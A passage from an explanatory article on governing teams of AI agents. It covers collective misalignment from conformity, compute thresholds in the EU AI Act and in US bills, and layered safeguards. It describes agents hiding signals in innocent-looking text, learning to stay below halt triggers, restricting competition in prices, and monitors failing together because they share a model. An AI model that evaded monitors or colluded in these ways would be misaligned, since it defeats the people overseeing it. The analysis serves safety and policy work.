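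The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as an organisation shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis job, but stayed at 0.14 on news recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone. Better training of single agents can therefore fix the problem in some settings, but a developer would have to test the team to know which ones.

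Pressure to agree can also change how a group behaves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others thought and chose again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion usually followed the formula

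½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

where *m* is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group. In this formula *β* measures conformity, and *h* is the model's own bias toward the first opinion.

Suppose *β* is 2 and the bias *h* is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time, so the group tends to settle on it. But if only 10 per cent of the group start with that opinion, an agent picks it just 6 per cent of the time, so support shrinks further and the group gets stuck with the opinion its members like less. If the bias is 0.4 instead, an agent in the same position picks the first opinion 17 per cent of the time, and the group recovers.

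More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could trap Google's Gemma 3 27B in this way, compared with 30 per cent for OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents left. On another question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers describe the numbers needed as small, but 35 agents are 41 per cent of the enlarged group.

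In this experiment, "misaligned" means only that a group settled on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. Some of the questions were political ones on which people disagree, and the agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found similar reversals in a game where agents had to agree on a word. It also found cases where interaction strengthened a bias or produced one from neutral preferences.

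*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that no study of this kind has established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. Working in a group may therefore expose faults the members already had rather than create new ones. The difference hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to deploy a team, since testing the members individually would have missed the bad behaviour in either case.

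### What the laws measure

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model, including later fine-tuning. These developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

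Neither threshold counts the computation used to run a finished model. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Running ten thousand copies doesn't change that, because they are all copies of one model. To write 130 billion tokens, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem, the copies would need about 2 × 10²² operations. That is roughly a five-hundredth of the EU threshold, and none of it would count toward the total. Ten different models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each would together have used nine times the EU threshold, but none would cross it.

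A team of such models could therefore be free of the duties that the thresholds trigger, such as testing for systemic risks, publishing a safety plan and reporting failures. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can get harmful results by combining models that are each safe alone, as Shen and colleagues note.

The European Commission can place a model below the EU's compute threshold in the systemic-risk class because of its abilities or its number of users. Computation used to generate training data also counts toward the threshold, which matters if a developer trains a new model on a collective's answers. The Act also has rules for whole systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, however many models they contain. These rules do not apply yet, and they depend on a system's purpose rather than its capability. SB 53 does not let regulators designate smaller models in this way, but it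 does require large developers to manage the risks of using their own frontier models internally, which would include running them in swarms.

US federal proposals have changed quickly. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill that Representative Lori Trahan's office published in June, defined an AI model as a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A team of different models has several sets, so it would not be a model in this sense. In July, the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead used a 2020 law's definition of AI, which refers to a "machine-based system" and could describe a team. However, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, describes coverage thresholds based on compute, revenue and spending, which the regulator could raise. If teams of weaker models turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would need to lower those thresholds.

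Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other bills have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would set up a regulator to oversee tests of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use is important for collectives because OpenAI ran its Navier–Stokes agents on an unreleased model.

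The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's AI abilities grow and require human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would apply to a team of agents doing that research, whatever the size of its models. None of the three bills is law, and most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

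### How far people can supervise a team

There is a good case that rules based on single models will catch most dangerous collectives. The strongest collectives so far have run on the strongest models, and a single agent running a Moonshot AI model twice beat a swarm running that model's predecessor. Large collectives also need a lot of inference compute. The Navier–Stokes work would have cost millions of dollars at public prices, and few people can run 10,000 agents without a cloud company noticing. There is less protection against small teams of agents, since Anthropic's compiler cost under $20,000 and any Kimi subscriber can start a swarm.

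A team may also be easier to supervise than a single model of equal ability, because most agents communicate in ordinary language, while a network's internal calculations are very hard to interpret. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulating visible interactions between agents might be easier than aligning a single opaque model. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse teams of agents can address the concern that AI can't explain its conclusions. They also note that most work on AI safety assumes a single powerful system.

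Readable messages are useful only if somebody reads them, and a person who read one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than two and a half years to get through the 2.7 million from the Navier–Stokes run. Other models would have to do most of the reading, and they may miss the same things the agents do. The messages were also probably a small share of what the agents wrote, so a monitor would need to read the agents' reasoning too. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, add that agents can hide signals in innocent-looking text, such as a product description or a pattern of prices.

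The most important threat to readability may be that developers have good reasons to abandon text. Teams of models that passed each other internal states were much faster than teams that used text, and sometimes more accurate, but people can't read those states. If this method also works for large models, a company that insists on readable messages will have slower and perhaps less capable teams of models than competitors that don't.

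Internal states are harder to read than text, but the physical limits on communication partly offset this. Large models that exchange internal states continuously need fast links, so such a group has to stay in roughly one data centre, where inspectors could find it. Agents that exchange text can be on different continents, which may make them harder to locate.

### Safeguards for the whole group

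Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for markets in which agents trade services:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Barriers between the market and the open internet, verified owners for all agents, automatic halts when activity surges |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop it, alignment training |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, searches for unusually capable clusters of agents, independent human inspectors |
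| Regulation | Legal liability, safety standards, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power |

The market would also charge agents for harm they do to others. If an agent filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent redundant, for instance, it would pay a high fee for making everyone else's searches worse.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A market cut off from the world is safe but has little economic value, and each connection to the world is a possible escape route. Human reviewers could have too much to check. Agents might learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers a halt, so the triggers may have to remain secret. Safety checks take time and computation, which gives careless agents an advantage unless customers pay extra for certified ones. Most of these measures are not yet fully developed.

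Pierucci and colleagues build on this proposal with a "governance graph". It specifies which agents may take which actions, what others can observe, the penalty for each violation, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Designated agents or people enforce it. They aim to make obeying the rules the most profitable choice, even for an agent whose training has failed to give it good values. Pierucci and colleagues developed the idea partly to deal with agents that set prices for competing firms and can learn to restrict competition without being told to.

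In the organisations that Shen and colleagues tested, simple review steps did not close the ethics gap, because reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. This suggests that enforcers need to see the whole task and have the power to stop it. But the more power they have, the more damage they can do if somebody takes control of them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could capture the system and turn it against its purpose.

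Several layers of protection also help only if they fail in different circumstances, as with majority votes. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all of them. If one event in 20 gets past every layer because the monitors run on the same model as the agents they watch, at least 500 times as many get through.
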